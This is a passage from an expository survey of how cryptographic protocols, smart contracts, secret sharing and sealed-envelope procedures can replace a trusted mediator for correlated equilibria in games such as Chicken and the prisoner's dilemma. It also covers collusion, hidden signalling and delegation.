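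This resembles oblivious transfer, a basic tool of cryptography. In one form, a sender transmits a bit that reaches the receiver half the time, and the sender never learns whether it arrived. Hubáček and colleagues prove that any protocol that gives these drivers 14 each can be turned into oblivious transfer. Oblivious transfer is enough to build secure two-party computation for any task, so a protocol for this game is too. Hubáček and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for every correlated equilibrium payoff that lotteries over Nash equilibria cannot achieve.

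Some lotteries need no such assumptions. *On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games* (Wang, Rane and Ishwar, 2013) characterizes the lotteries that players can draw securely even if they might cheat and have unlimited computing power. Which lotteries qualify depends on whether the players can speak simultaneously.

### A smart contract that holds deposits

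A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Anyone can read the contract's code, and the contract can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. *Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria* (2025) uses a smart contract to help players draw private advice. In one version, a secret random number determines the first player's action, and oblivious transfer then selects the second player's.

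Hubáček and Yeo give up private advice altogether and use deposits to make players follow a public plan:

1. Each player deposits money with the contract.
2. The contract draws an outcome from the agreed lottery and publishes all of it.
3. The players play the game, which the contract can't observe.
4. Both players simultaneously report whether the other followed the plan. If Row confirms that Column did, Column's deposit is returned. If not, the contract destroys it. Column's report decides what happens to Row's deposit in the same way.

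Player i's deposit is

dᵢ = max uᵢ − min uᵢ + 1,

where the maximum is the player's highest payoff anywhere in the game, and the minimum is their lowest payoff among the outcomes that the contract might draw. The formula assumes that payoffs and deposits are in the same currency.

Suppose the contract always tells both drivers to swerve. The deposit is 7 − 6 + 1 = 2. A driver who dares gets 7 but loses the deposit, which leaves 5, so swerving is better. Each driver then gets 6 every time, which no correlated equilibrium can achieve. Hubáček and Yeo use a deposit of 10 in their example, which deters daring more strongly.

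The same method works in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 6, so losing a deposit of 5 leaves the defector with only 1. The contract can outperform an ordinary mediator in these games because it penalizes disobedience, while the mediator only gives advice.

The contract may draw only Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which neither player could get more without the other getting less. If it announced a crash, the drivers would agree to do something better and then each confirm that the other had followed the plan. In Chicken, the three outcomes without a crash are all Pareto-optimal.

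The reports are a weak point because a player's report affects only the other player's deposit, which leaves no reason either to lie or to be honest. If the drivers expected each other to confirm everything, the deposits would deter neither of them. Hubáček and Yeo suggest that players would report honestly to protect their reputations, but they leave analyzing repeated play for later work. Destroying both deposits after any complaint would be worse, since a victim would then lose money by complaining.

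The contract also needs a source of randomness that the players can't influence. Hubáček and Yeo recommend a public service such as the one run by the US standards agency NIST. The players then have to trust that service, unless the contract always picks the same outcome.

### Extortion

Each player controls the other's deposit, so Row could demand money from Column in return for an honest report. This threat is weak on its own, because Column has no reason to pay if Row might take the money and destroy the deposit anyway.

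A second smart contract can make the threat believable. Row locks up a larger sum, which the contract returns only if Row keeps their word. Hubáček and Yeo reply that Column can threaten Row in return. Row gets the locked money back only if Column responds in a certain way, so Column can threaten to withhold that response unless Row pays. In their model, Column wins this contest if Column has at least as much money as Row.

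They conclude that the protocol is safe from extortion if every outcome it might draw pays both players equally, as (6, 6) does. With (7, 2), the richer driver can extort the poorer one. The second contract leaves public evidence, so the victim could go to court, but would rather pay any demand smaller than the legal fees.

These conclusions assume that the players' identities are known, that a court can punish extortion and that neither player has money beyond their deposit and winnings. The last assumption is especially fragile, since a driver with outside savings could win the contest even after an equal outcome. The players also still rely partly on a trusted third party, because they need the court.

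### What happens if the codes break

Reports have to be simultaneous because a player who reports first loses leverage over the other. To approximate this, Hubáček and Yeo have each player encrypt their report and hide the key in a time-lock puzzle. Solving the puzzle requires repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after division by a product of two large primes. Extra computers don't speed this up, but someone who knows the primes can solve it faster. If a player never releases the key, the contract can eventually recover it by solving the puzzle.

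These puzzles are secure only if factoring large numbers is hard. The list protocol can use ElGamal encryption, which relies on the difficulty of recovering an exponent like the 6 in the toy example, or the Goldwasser–Micali scheme, which an efficient way to factor large numbers would break. AI could undermine these kinds of assumptions. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected systems, but said that NIST's standards for resisting quantum computers were not among them.

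If Column could break the encryption during the list protocol, Column could read the shuffled list and always choose the pair in which Row swerves and Column dares. Every proof would still be valid, so Row wouldn't notice. But the encryption has to hold only until both drivers have moved, because breaking it later reveals only what advice they received.

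## Protocols that withstand coalitions and faulty players

In the four-player version of Chicken, Row and Ben could identify the ticket by combining what they knew. Nash equilibrium doesn't rule out this kind of collusion, because it requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone. In a computer network, one person may run several accounts, and some machines may be broken or hacked. A protocol used there has to keep working when several players deviate at once, including some who don't respond to incentives.

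### Coalitions and unpredictable players

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes an equilibrium that any two players can break. Each player chooses 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, everyone gets 1. If exactly two players choose 1, those two get 2 and the others get nothing. In every other case, everyone gets nothing. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium because no player gains by switching alone, but any two players gain by switching together.

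An equilibrium is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can deviate in a way that benefits all its members, even if they pool their private information. A Nash equilibrium is therefore 1-resilient. A stricter version requires that no such coalition can deviate in a way that benefits even one member. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues prefer this version in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* because one member may control the rest, for example by hijacking their computers.

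The best lottery for Chicken isn't 2-resilient, since the drivers would each get 6 instead of 5.25 by agreeing always to swerve. Each would then be tempted to dare, but k-resilience counts joint deviations even if the members might betray each other.

Resilience protects against deviators who want to gain, but not against those who do damage for other reasons. In another of Halpern's examples, everyone in a bargaining group gets 2 if they all stay at the table. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get nothing. No coalition gains by leaving, but a single person who leaves makes everyone else worse off. An equilibrium is t-immune if up to t players can do anything without making any of the others worse off, so the bargaining equilibrium isn't even 1-immune.

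The t players may be malicious, have faulty machines, or simply have unexpected tastes. For example, sharing files on the Gnutella network burdened users and brought them no obvious benefit. Almost 70% of users shared nothing, but the top 1% of sharers supplied nearly half of all responses.

An equilibrium is (k,t)-robust if it is t-immune and no coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating, no matter what up to t other players do, including helping the coalition. Even with a mediator, some games have no (k,t)-robust equilibrium except in the ordinary case of k = 1 and t = 0. The protocols in this section only preserve whatever robustness the mediator's plan already has.

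### Splitting a secret

The protocols rely on secret sharing, which Adi Shamir introduced in 1979. Suppose there are four players, at most one of whom will deviate, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 7. To share the secret 5, its owner picks a random slope, say 3, and privately gives each player x the value 5 + 3x. The table shows these shares, the shares of a second secret, and the sum and product of each player's two shares.

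| | Secret | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 3x | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 + 2x | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Sum: 4 + 5x | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Product: 2 + 6x² | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

One share reveals nothing, because for every possible secret exactly one line passes through it. Two shares determine the line and therefore the secret.

Suppose player 3 falsely reports 2 instead of 0 as its share of the first secret. The other three shares still lie on one line. An incorrect line can pass through the false share and at most one honest share, so the players can trust any line that fits three shares. If player 4 were absent, the reported shares would be 1, 4 and 2. Each pair would give a different line, with secrets of 5, 4 and 1, and nobody could tell which was right.

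To withstand k deviators, the owner uses a random polynomial of degree k, such as a parabola for k = 2. Any k + 1 shares are enough to recover the secret, while k shares reveal nothing about it. A player who finds 2k + 1 shares that fit one such polynomial knows that at least k + 1 of them are honest, so the polynomial is correct. Since k players may lie, the group needs at least 3k + 1 members to guarantee 2k + 1 honest shares. The owner might also cheat by handing out shares that fit no polynomial of the right degree, so the players run checks that expose this without revealing the secret.

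### Running the mediator's program on shares

The players can calculate with secrets that none of them knows. To add two secrets, each player adds their own two shares. Multiplication is harder because the products of the players' shares lie on a parabola, which takes three shares to determine instead of the two needed for a line. Further multiplications would increase the number of shares needed again.

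The players can get back to a line by treating each product as a new secret. Players 1, 2 and 3 each share their product along a fresh random line. For any parabola, the value at zero is 3 times player 1's value, minus 3 times player 2's, plus player 3's. Here that is 3 − 15 + 0 = −12, which leaves a remainder of 2, the correct answer. Each player applies the same formula to the new shares they received, and the results are shares of this answer along a line. Further checks stop anyone from sharing a false product.

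Additions and multiplications are enough to compute any function with finitely many inputs and outputs. In 1988, Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson showed how to do this securely against k cheats when there are more than 3k players. This is secure multiparty computation, which extends secure two-party computation to larger groups. Geffner and Halpern use it to replace a mediator:

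1. Each player shares their type and a random number from 1 to N.
2. The players run the mediator's program on the shares. The random numbers together select a ticket, as in a jointly controlled lottery. The program then works out everyone's action from the ticket and the types.
3. Each player now holds one share of every recommendation, and sends it to the player whose recommendation it is.
4. Each player reconstructs their own recommendation and follows it.

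A coalition of up to k players does not learn the ticket, and it learns nothing about other players' types and recommendations beyond what its own members' types and recommendations imply.

### How many players are enough

Abraham, Dolev, Rica Gonen and Halpern combined these methods with incentives in 2006. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2008) gives a fuller list of thresholds, all of which assume that every pair of players can communicate privately.

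| Number of players | What else the players need | Minimum for k = 1, t = 0 | Minimum for k = 1, t = 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3k + 3t | Nothing | 4 | 7 | Exact |
| More than 2k + 3t | Known payoffs and a punishment strategy | 3 | 6 | Exact |
| More than 2k + 2t | A way to broadcast to everyone | 3 | 5 | Approximate |
| More than k + 3t | Cryptography | 2 | 5 | Approximate |
| More than k + t | Cryptography and a trusted registry of public keys | 2 | 3 | Approximate |

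In an approximate result, a player may still gain by deviating, but the players can make that gain as small as they like. With more than 3k + 3t players, the same protocol works whatever the payoffs are, because deviators can't corrupt the calculation or learn anything from it. Protecting against deals between any two players, like the one between Row and Ben, raises the minimum from four players to seven.

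The case of one self-interested and one faulty player shows why punishment reduces the number of players needed by one. Each secret is now shared as points on a parabola, so two deviators can't work it out from their own shares. A false parabola meets the true one in at most two points, so it fits at most two honest shares and the deviators' two false ones.

- **Seven players.** At least five shares are honest, so the players can trust any parabola that fits five.
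- **Six players.** The players still insist on five matching shares. The faulty player alone can't prevent this, because the other five match. If the self-interested player lies too, there may not be five matching shares, and the others switch to the punishment strategy. The faulty player may not care, but the self-interested player does worse than by being honest.
- **Five players.** To prevent a lone faulty player from stopping the protocol, the others have to accept four matching shares. But two lies and two honest shares can also match, on a false parabola.

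The punishment must leave deviators worse off even if k + t players refuse to join in. Abraham and colleagues don't require the punishment to be an equilibrium, so the players might not want to carry it out.

### Why some protocols can't have a deadline

With more than 3k + 3t players, the protocol can finish within a fixed number of rounds. Abraham and colleagues prove that no fixed limit works for every game with 2k + 3t + 1 to 3k + 3t players. In their three-player example, the players hold shares of a secret, and each prefers to be among the few who learn it. As in Vida and Forges's two-player example, a player can send a false message in the last round that matters and still learn the secret, when it is too late to punish them.

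The solution is again to hide which round uses the real secret. In a version from Abraham and colleagues, the players receive new shares in each round, which encode the real secret with probability α and a dummy value otherwise. The players reveal their shares simultaneously, and stop permanently if anyone withholds a share.

Suppose a player gets 1 if everyone learns the secret, 2 if that player alone learns it, and 0 if nobody does. Holding back a share gives an expected payoff of at most 2α, so honesty is at least as good if α is no more than 1/2. At α = 1/2, the talk lasts two rounds on average. If learning the secret alone were worth 100, α could be at most 1/100 and the talk would last about 100 rounds on average. The expected length must depend on the payoffs in this way when there are 2k + 2t players or fewer, but larger groups can avoid this dependence.

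The impossibility of a deadline also exposed an error in Ben-Porath's *Cheap talk in games with incomplete information*, which used a conversation of fixed length for three or more players. Ben-Porath's 2021 correction covers four or more players. Three players can reach a Nash equilibrium through a conversation without a deadline, but in 2023 Geffner and Halpern described the corresponding question for sequential equilibrium as open.

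### Why smaller groups fail

The limits on group size come largely from Byzantine agreement, a classic problem in computer science. The members of a group must reach the same decision even though some may tell different members different things. Without signatures or similar tools, they can't guarantee this if a third or more of them are faulty.

Abraham and colleagues turn the problem into a game in which players can profit from disagreement. In the three-player case, each player starts with a random bit, then outputs a bit and declares themselves "good" or "bad". The outcome is a success if at least two good players output the same bit, which must be their starting bit if all the good players started with the same one. In a success, good players who output that bit get 1 and everyone else gets 0. In a failure, good players get 0 and bad players get 16.

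A mediator can collect the starting bits and announce the majority. Everyone then gets a payoff of 1, and no single player can cause a failure. Without the mediator, one player can make the other two fail at least one time in six, whatever protocol the three use. That player can declare themselves bad and expect a payoff of at least 16/6 (about 2.7) instead of 1. So no protocol can replace the mediator in this game. The argument extends to larger numbers of players by replacing each of the three with a group of up to k + t people.

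These proofs show that in some games, no protocol can replace the mediator when the group is too small. In other games, groups that small may still manage without one.

### Silent players and slow ones

In the protocols so far, players communicate in rounds, so everyone notices when a message is missing. On the internet, a message may take any amount of time to arrive, so nobody can distinguish a silent player from one whose message is late.

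Suppose again that there are four players and one might deviate. They can't wait for all four shares of a secret, because one might never arrive. But if they use only three, the missing share may belong to an honest player with a slow connection, and one of the three may be false. Adding a fifth player solves the problem, because the players can then wait for four shares, at least three of which come from honest players and are on the correct line.

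*Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) shows that more than 4k + 4t players are enough in general. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) proves that smaller groups can't always succeed. For one self-interested and one faulty player, the minimum rises from seven players to nine, or stays at seven if a small error is acceptable. With known payoffs and a suitable punishment, it rises from six to eight, or stays at six with a small error.

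The punishment works differently here because players may wait forever. Each player leaves a "will", an instruction for what to do in the game if the conversation never ends, and players punish through these wills. If the rules instead impose a default move on anyone who hasn't acted, a punishment strategy helps only if it consists of those default moves.

Delays also create new ways to cheat. In an online auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a seller who sees bids as they arrive can insert a fake bid just below the highest. Abraham and colleagues require that no player gain by deviating, whatever the pattern of delays, because nobody can say how likely each pattern is.

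### What players believe after an error

A protocol can be a k-resilient Nash equilibrium and still give players a reason to deviate after something has gone wrong. In an example adapted from Geffner and Halpern, seven players each choose a number from 1 to 7. Each player gets a payoff of 1 if the group chooses fewer than five different numbers, and 0 otherwise. The mediator assigns each player a different number at random. If everyone follows the mediator, they all get 0, and no pair can change that by deviating, because the other five players still choose five different numbers.

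Suppose a pair of players sees contradictory messages while running the protocol that replaces the mediator. They may suspect that two other players have the same number. If so, the pair could copy that number, and everyone would get 1.

Geffner and Halpern remove this temptation by giving every coalition of up to k players "paranoid" beliefs. Its members believe that outsiders have lied only to the coalition, not to each other. They therefore expect the outsiders to complete the calculation correctly, whatever the coalition does. To justify these beliefs, Geffner and Halpern assume that players make mistakes with tiny probabilities that rise steeply from round to round. Even one early lie between outsiders is then less likely than any number of recent lies to the coalition.

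With these beliefs, more than 3k players can reach any k-resilient sequential equilibrium that a mediator could achieve, provided its probabilities are rational numbers. Without rounds, they need more than 4k players. The result covers coalitions but not additional faulty players. Sequential equilibrium requires only that some pattern of mistakes could justify the beliefs, even if that pattern is unrealistic. For example, real players who received four contradictory messages might well blame a single early fault.

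### Costs, identities and shared faults

The theorems don't account for the effort of communicating and computing. In the basic asynchronous protocol, the bound on the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of players, the number of messages in the mediated version and the size of the mediator's program. In an example from Halpern, someone can earn $10 by correctly saying whether a large number is prime, lose $10 by getting it wrong, or take $1 for saying nothing. If the analysis ignores the effort of computing, the only equilibrium is to give the right answer, but most people would take the dollar rather than do the work. Players in a protocol might likewise skip laborious checks if they expect everyone else to be honest.

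The players must still trust that nobody can intercept their private lines, and some protocols also depend on the registry of public keys. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they have moved the trust elsewhere, but think people may find these systems easier to trust than an intermediary.

The thresholds also refer to numbers of players, but a network may only be able to distinguish accounts. With 100 players, the basic protocol withstands 33 deviators. But if anyone can open new accounts, an attacker facing 66 honest players needs only 33 accounts to reach a third of the total, and the guarantee no longer applies. The protocol can't detect this, so something outside it has to establish that different accounts belong to different people.

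Abraham and colleagues defend the limit on coalition size by noting that large coalitions are hard to coordinate. This argument is much weaker when many players run copies of one program. A flaw that makes one copy deviate may make all of them deviate in the same way, without communicating. If 40 of the 100 players used the same faulty software, a single error could make more players deviate than the protocol can withstand.

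## Envelopes, ballot boxes and the problem of hidden signals

A protocol that replaces a mediator gives the players new moves. Hubáček and colleagues point out that players can quit halfway or reveal their own advice. Players can also send each other messages that the mediator would never have passed on. The new game may therefore have equilibria that the original lacked.

In *Rational Secure Computation and Ideal Mechanism Design*, Izmalkov, Micali and Lepinski use a small game to show that a single bit of hidden communication can change the players' payoffs. Row is equally likely to be type a or type b, and only Row knows which. Row chooses top or bottom, Column chooses left or right, and each sends their choice privately to a mediator. If Row is type a, both players get 2 for top and left. If Row is type b, both get 1 for bottom and right. Every other combination gives both players 0.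 In equilibrium, Column either always chooses left, for an expected payoff of 1, or always chooses right, for 0.5. If Row could signal the type, Column could respond to it and each player would expect 1.5.

Both players gain from the signal here, but the designer of a mechanism often has other people to protect. In a US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auction of radio spectrum, bidders signalled to each other through the auction and divided the licences at low prices, even though the rules banned explicit collusion. Alwen, shelat and Visconti, in *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model*, warn that running such an auction with a cryptographic protocol could give bidders an even better way to signal.

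### Hiding a message in random numbers

Bidders could hide a signal in the toy encryption scheme from the two-player list protocol. The sender's random number determines what an encrypted 2 looks like. A random number of 3 gives the pair (8, 3), 5 gives (9, 6), and the protocol accepts either pair. Two bidders could agree beforehand that an even first number means "I will leave the northern licences to you" and an odd one means the opposite. The sender would then keep picking random numbers until the first number in the pair is even or odd, as the message requires.

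With realistic encryption, an observer can't distinguish this from honest behaviour, because any honest player might have picked the same number. Banning certain messages doesn't help either, because secure protocols need random choices to protect privacy, and almost any random choice can carry a hidden message. Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali's *Verifiably Secure Devices* gives the example of a player who has about 1,000 possible reports when sending ten bits to a mediator, but may have more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies in a standard protocol.

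Hidden signals matter only if the players can't already communicate freely. In *Bridging Game Theory and Cryptography*, Katz distinguishes colluders who can only plan ahead from those who can also talk after receiving their recommendations. A lottery may be stable against advance planning but not against players who compare their recommendations, which hidden signals would let them do.

### Perfect implementation

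*Perfect Implementation* (Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali, 2010) sets a stricter standard for replacing a mediator. It starts with mechanisms in which each player privately submits one report and the mediator announces an outcome, such as an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

An auctioneer could open the bids in private and announce only the winner and the price. But a winner who bid $1,000 and is told to pay $999 can't tell whether anyone bid $999. The auctioneer could instead open every bid in public, which would prove the price is right but reveal what everyone was willing to pay. Bidders who distrust the auctioneer or want to keep their bids private may bid less than the item is worth to them, or stay away.

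A perfect implementation avoids both problems by using a verifiable mediator, who performs only public actions that everyone can check. It must meet three conditions:

- **Strategy:** each player's strategies match their strategies in the original mechanism one for one, and matching strategies lead to the same outcomes.
- **Privacy:** no group of players can learn more than it would have learned in the original.
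- **Complexity:** the number of physical steps is at most a fixed multiple of the number of steps needed to compute the outcome.

The first condition preserves all equilibria and payoffs and adds no new equilibria. Protocols that replace a mediator with conversation usually guarantee only that one chosen equilibrium is preserved.

The third condition rules out a simple scheme that would otherwise work. Suppose two players each have two possible reports. The mediator publicly seals the four possible outcomes in envelopes and lays them out in a square. Row secretly moves the row for their report to the top, Column secretly moves the column for theirs to the left, and the mediator opens the top-left envelope. With 150-bit reports, this would take 2³⁰⁰ envelopes, more than the number of particles in the universe.

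### Computing with sealed envelopes

Izmalkov and colleagues instead calculate one bit at a time. They use identical small envelopes, larger envelopes that hold several small ones in a fixed order, and a ballot box that shuffles its contents like a bingo machine, so that nobody knows the new order.

Their method uses five envelopes for each bit, but two are enough to show one of its main steps. The contents 1, 2 stand for the bit 0, and 2, 1 for the bit 1. Suppose Row submits a 1 and Column a 0, and the mediator wants a sealed bit that records whether the two bits differ.

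1. The mediator puts Row's first envelope and Column's first envelope together in a large envelope, and does the same with their second envelopes.
2. The ballot box shuffles the two large envelopes.
3. The mediator takes out the small envelopes, keeping them in their new order, and publicly opens Row's.
4. If Row's envelopes read 2, 1, the mediator swaps Column's two sealed envelopes. If they read 1, 2, the mediator leaves them alone.

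| | The box keeps the order | The box swaps the order |
|---|---|---|
| **Row's envelopes, now open** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Column's envelopes, still sealed** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **What the mediator does to Column's** | Swaps them | Leaves them |
| **Sealed result** | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |

The result is 1 either way, which correctly records that the bits differ. The opened envelopes are equally likely to read (1, 2) or (2, 1) whatever Row submitted, so they reveal nothing about Row's bit. If the mediator opened the result and the drivers in Chicken used it to decide who dares, the procedure would be a jointly controlled lottery.

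A random bit that nobody has chosen is even simpler to make. The mediator publicly seals a 0 in one large envelope and a 1 in another, uses the box to shuffle them, destroys one, and keeps the contents of the other sealed.

Computing whether two bits are both 1 requires five envelopes per bit, and each bit now stands for an instruction to rearrange five objects. A 0 means "leave them alone". A 1 means "rotate the last three" for the first bit and "rotate the first, second and fifth" for the second. The mediator combines the sealed instructions to carry out the first, then the second, then undo the first, then undo the second. If either bit is 0, the steps cancel and the objects return to their original order. If both are 1, the objects end up in a different order, because the result of the two rotations depends on which comes first. A fixed relabelling then turns this result into the usual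 code for 1. The computer scientist David Barrington discovered this method of calculating with rearrangements in the 1980s.

This step takes 309 physical operations, and flipping a bit takes 56. By combining these two steps with copying and random bits, the mediator can compute any function with finitely many inputs and outputs. At the end, the mediator opens only the envelopes that hold the outcome. The players can't signal during the computation because they do nothing after handing in their envelopes.

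A player might hand in envelopes that don't encode a bit, such as five that read 2, 2, 2, 3, 3. To catch this, the mediator makes sealed copies of each bit, flips one copy, shuffles it with an unflipped one and opens both. A valid bit always produces one 0 and one 1 in random order. This test or the copying step exposes invalid contents without revealing anyone else's report. The mediator then destroys the remaining envelopes, and the rules can include a fine for the cheat.

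For two players with 150-bit reports and an outcome that takes 300 elementary steps to compute, the procedure needs fewer than 140,000 operations. That is far more practical than 2³⁰⁰ envelopes, but at ten seconds per operation it would still take 16 days without a break.

### When the players still have to act

The drivers in Chicken still have to move after they get their advice, so even a random number that reveals nothing about anyone's report can change the game.

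Izmalkov and colleagues illustrate this with a game that contains a version of Chicken and two further outcomes, one that gives Row 100 and Column nothing, and one that does the reverse. Both players do very badly if they choose actions from different parts of the game. A mediator who uses the uniform lottery for Chicken gives each player 10/3 on average. The players would rather toss a coin to decide who gets the 100, which would give each of them 50 on average, but they have no coin that both can see, and their private advice doesn't provide one. Envelopes opened in public can serve as that coin. If they read 1, 2, the players can choose the outcome that gives Row the 100, and if they read 2, 1, the one that gives it to Column. The mediator's intended lottery then has no effect. Izmalkov and colleagues compare such shared randomness to pollution.

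The remedy is to make every public record the same. In the two-envelope example, the mediator privately looks at Row's shuffled envelopes, reseals them and puts each back in a large envelope with its partner from Column. The mediator then secretly arranges the large envelopes so that Row's numbers are in the order 1, 2, and opens Row's envelopes in public. Everyone sees 1, 2 every time, which proves that the mediator arranged them correctly. The mediator sees only random numbers, which reveal nothing about the players' bits. Finally, the mediator hands each player a sealed recommendation.

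The best lottery for Chicken needs two sealed random bits. Row dares if both are 1, Column dares if the first is 1 and the second is 0, and otherwise both swerve. Computing this advice with the simpler public method takes about 750 operations, or roughly two hours at ten seconds per operation. A method that keeps the public record fixed takes longer.

In earlier work on "rational secure computation", the players handled the envelopes themselves, so the protocol had to leave each player only one acceptable action at every point after they had committed to a report. For example, a player who could choose the order of five envelopes would have 120 options, enough to hide more than six bits of information, so the ballot box determined the order instead. *Subcontracted Rational SFE* (Lepinski and Micali, 2005) had a referee handle the envelopes, so that players only had to submit them.

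### Collusion-free protocols

Players who are far apart can't gather round a ballot box, so *Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) uses envelopes only before the game begins and does the rest digitally. Its main example is poker, where two players gain an illegal advantage if they secretly share information about their hands.

1. Before anyone receives a card, the players generate all the random numbers they will need. They could hide messages in these, but they don't yet know anything about their hands.
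2. During the game, every message goes to everyone. For each poker move, there is exactly one message that the other players will accept, and it includes a proof that it is the right one.

The envelopes are necessary because a cheat who chose a secret key alone could tell it to an accomplice before the protocol began, and the accomplice could then read messages meant to be secret. Instead, each player's key depends on random numbers from all the other players, who put them on the table in sealed envelopes before anyone receives an envelope. This works only if at least one of those other players is honest.

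Lepinski and colleagues prove that preventing collusion in some games requires the players' actions to be public, as well as their messages. In ordinary poker, everyone can see which cards a player replaces. If the others could see only how many, no collusion-free protocol using envelopes and public messages would exist.

Alwen, shelat and Visconti take the opposite approach and pass every message through a digital mediator, which blinds it by adding randomness, as Column did in the list protocol. The pair (8, 3) might become (13, 12), which would erase a signal hidden in the first number being even. A corrupt mediator could let the players collude, but couldn't read their secrets or falsify the result. In an FCC auction, bidders would rely on the agency to prevent collusion, which it already wants to do, but wouldn't have to trust its staff with their bids. The 2008 paper builds only two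 components of such a system, a digital sealed envelope and a zero-knowledge proof. Players could also still signal by choosing when to quit.

### When players have another way to talk

A protocol can be collusion-free on its own and still help players who have a small outside channel communicate more than that channel can carry. *Collusion-Preserving Computation* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which a mediator accepts a 200-bit message from one player and returns a random 100-bit password. The mediator gives the message to a second player only if that player supplies the password. Without outside contact, the second player has almost no chance of guessing the password. But if the players can exchange 100 bits elsewhere, the first can send the password and the second can use it to get the 200-bit message.

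A collusion-preserving protocol rules this out. It must not let players communicate more than they could with the original mediator and the same outside channels, whatever those channels are. This matters when people play several games at once, because a leak in one protocol can serve as an outside channel for another.

Alwen and colleagues give a general method for a large class of tasks, also using a digital mediator. They prove that any replacement for this mediator must keep the players isolated from each other, supply its own randomness, and be programmable for different tasks. If the cryptography holds, the players no longer have to trust the mediator to compute the result correctly or keep their information private, but they still have to trust it to keep them apart and deliver the results fairly.

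### What the players still have to trust

Izmalkov and colleagues acknowledge that they replace trust in a mediator with trust in a device that shuffles envelopes, but they consider this a large improvement. An ordinary mediator must compute correctly and in private, erase every trace of the computation and keep the secrets for life, while the device only has to shuffle. Lotteries and casinos already rely on similar machines when the stakes are high.

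The whole construction depends on that one job, however. Suppose the maker of the box in the two-envelope example had rigged it never to change the order. Row's opened envelopes would then show Row's bit to anyone who knew about the rigging. The result would still be correct and every public step would look normal, so the other players would notice nothing. A small mark on an envelope could also reveal the shuffle, even if the box worked properly. In a random draw, a rigged box could also decide the outcome.

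The players can rely less on the box's maker by passing the envelopes through several boxes, each supplied by a different player. As in a jointly controlled lottery, the final order is random if at least one box shuffles fairly and secretly. But extra boxes don't help against marked envelopes, and someone still has to watch to make sure nobody swaps or opens an envelope.

Alwen, shelat and Visconti doubt that anyone could control all the physical details. Besides marks, they say players could signal through the timing of each action or even the temperature of the envelopes. Lepinski and colleagues accept that their protocol can't stop players from winking or coughing. It only ensures that players can't cheat through the protocol itself.

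The box is also hard to replace online. Players in a room can see the envelopes go in and come out, but remote players would have to rely on someone to supply the randomness. Alwen, shelat and Visconti argue that this party would have so much power it might as well be the trusted mediator. Katz thinks secure envelopes, too, probably can't be reproduced over the internet without trusted parties. A sealed processor running known code could replace the box remotely, but its users would have to trust the manufacturer instead of watching the box.

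## Mediators that act for the players, and mediators that learn

Advice alone can't sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

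A mediator can do more if players may let it act for them, which is called delegation. The mediator announces in advance what it will do for those who delegate, and its plan can depend on which players delegate. Players who don't delegate choose their own actions.

### Making cooperation conditional

Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Each player now has three choices.

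| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Row delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by delegating, 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1, 1 and 0 from the same three choices. If Column delegates, Row gets 2, 1 and 0. Delegating is never worse than either alternative, and it beats defecting when Column delegates, so it is weakly dominant for Row and, by symmetry, for Column.

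Both players defecting is still an equilibrium, because a player who switches to delegating alone still gets 1, the same as from defecting. But this also means that a player in this game loses nothing by trying the mediator.

### What delegation can sustain

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory of these mediators in 2009, and *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) summarizes it. The mediator's plan specifies a joint lottery over actions for each group of players who might delegate. If it is an equilibrium for everyone to delegate, the result is a mediated equilibrium. The mediator needs to know only whether each player delegates, so players don't have to report anything else.

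In a symmetric game, where all players have the same options and payoffs, some mediated equilibrium always achieves the highest possible total payoff. The mediator can assign the roles in the best outcome at random, so everyone expects an equal share. If one player refuses, the mediator has the others play a symmetric Nash equilibrium, which leaves the refuser with no more than that share. In these games, delegation closes the whole gap that the enforcement value measures.

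Monderer and Tennenholtz focused mainly on a stricter concept, strong mediated equilibrium, in which no group of players can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. In Chicken, one such equilibrium has the mediator swerve for both drivers if both delegate, and dare for a driver who delegates alone. Both drivers get 6 by delegating, while a driver who refuses alone gets at most 2. The two can't gain by deviating together, because no outcome or lottery gives both more than 6. Under the best lottery for a mediator who only advises, they can.

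Threats are also easier to believe when a mediator makes them. Players might not want to punish a cheat themselves, but a mediator to whom they have already handed their moves will follow its announced plan even if the punishment hurts them.

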